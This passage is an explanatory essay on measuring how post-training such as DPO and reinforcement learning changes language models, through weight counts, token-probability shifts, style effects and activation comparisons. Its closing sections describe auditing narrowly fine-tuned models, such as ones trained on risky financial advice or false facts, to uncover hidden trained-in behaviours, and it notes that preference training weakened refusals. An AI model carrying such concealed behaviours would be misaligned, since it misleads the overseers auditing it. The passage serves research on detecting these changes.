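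Even an accurate count of changed weights would not measure the effect on behaviour. Mukherjee and colleagues report that DPO changed 18.6% of the weights in the smaller Tülu 3 model, but that only 14% changed in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason at length through more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model. The two models differ greatly in size, but it would be unreasonable to infer from these numbers that Tülu's DPO stage had the larger effect.

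*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) describes a more extreme case, in which reinforcement learning adjusted just 13 numbers, or 26 bytes. A Qwen2.5 model with about 8 billion parameters trained this way reached 91% on a test of school mathematics. SFT needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same score. The 13 numbers control an adapter that can alter many weights at once, but 26 bytes cannot contain a method for solving mathematics problems. The model must already have had most of the ability, and the training directed it to use it.

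### How far token probabilities move

A measure closer to behaviour compares two models' next-token probabilities after the same text. In an early comparison, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that base models and their aligned versions would choose the same token at most positions, and that most differences involved stylistic words.

Newer studies of reinforcement learning find a similar pattern. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) measures the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they separate. The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions after training with the RLVR method DAPO, and at more than 98% after training with SimpleRL, another RLVR method that restricts updates more tightly. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports the same sparse pattern for GRPO, PPO and RLOO. These models learned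 from verifiable rewards, so the exact percentages may not apply to preference training.

Changing a model's predictions at very few positions can change the whole answer. Suppose a model refuses a request 90% of the time, and training reduces this to 10% by changing only the probabilities of the first token, "Sorry" or "Sure". If each kind of answer then continues as before for another 299 tokens, the model now usually complies even though training changed its predictions at only one of the 300 positions.

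Small shifts can also add up. Raising the probability of every token in a 500-token answer by 2% would barely change any single position, but it would make the whole answer about 20,000 times as likely. The share of positions that changed is therefore not enough alone to measure how much a late stage affected a model's answers.

### Large changes in style with little change in ability

A conspicuous change in a model's output does not necessarily reflect a deep change inside the model. DPO on Dolci made Llama 3.1 8B use much more bold text, emojis, tables, horizontal lines and em dashes. When Bhalla and colleagues tried to suppress these features one at a time during training, the others usually became less frequent too, which suggests that the model had learned a general decorated style rather than each feature separately.

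Two of the methods worked particularly well: ignoring the tokens that carried the style, and adjusting the reward to remove the advantage of using it. Both brought formatting close to its SFT level while generally preserving accuracy on a broad set of ability tests, which suggests that the easily visible change in style was largely separable from the model's abilities.

That result does not necessarily hold for values. DPO on the same data also weakened refusals, a change that would be missed by looking only at emoji use.

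### What activations add to behavioural tests

Researchers can also compare a model's activations on the same text before and after training. A common measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) trained copies of a 1-billion-parameter chat model on four separate tasks, including refusing harmful requests. The similarity between the copies' activations and the original model's never fell below 0.96.

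Two vectors of equal length with a similarity of 0.96 differ by about 28% of that length. When Chopra used a sparse autoencoder to break the same activations into features, the similarity fell as low as 0.557. This second figure may exaggerate the change, because a small change in the activations can switch a feature on or off, and because the autoencoder was built for the original model and may fit the trained one less well. Neither figure is a definitive measure of the change inside the model or a measure of its behaviour.

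Activations are more useful for finding out what changed than how much. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes tests on 33 models trained on narrow data, such as risky financial advice or false facts about baking. The researchers measured how training had changed each model's activations on the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts, and averaged the difference. They translated this average into related words, and added it back to the model to exaggerate its effect. For a model trained on false baking facts, the words included "culinary", and adding the difference back turned the model's answers into recipes.

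An AI investigator with this information was more than twice as good as one that could only chat with the models at identifying the general purpose of the training, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. A developer could use this method to find a behaviour that ordinary prompts had not revealed, then audit the preference data to help find the examples responsible. To confirm the cause, the developer would still need to change those examples, retrain the model and test its answers.

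These traces are probably much clearer than those of a real preference stage. The researchers attribute them to overfitting on examples that all share one subject, and mixing ordinary pretraining text into the training data mostly removed the traces. The researchers also warn that narrowly trained models may be unrealistic stand-ins for chat models, whose training covers many subjects. Even if a developer finds no such trace after preference training, the model's behaviour may still have changed.
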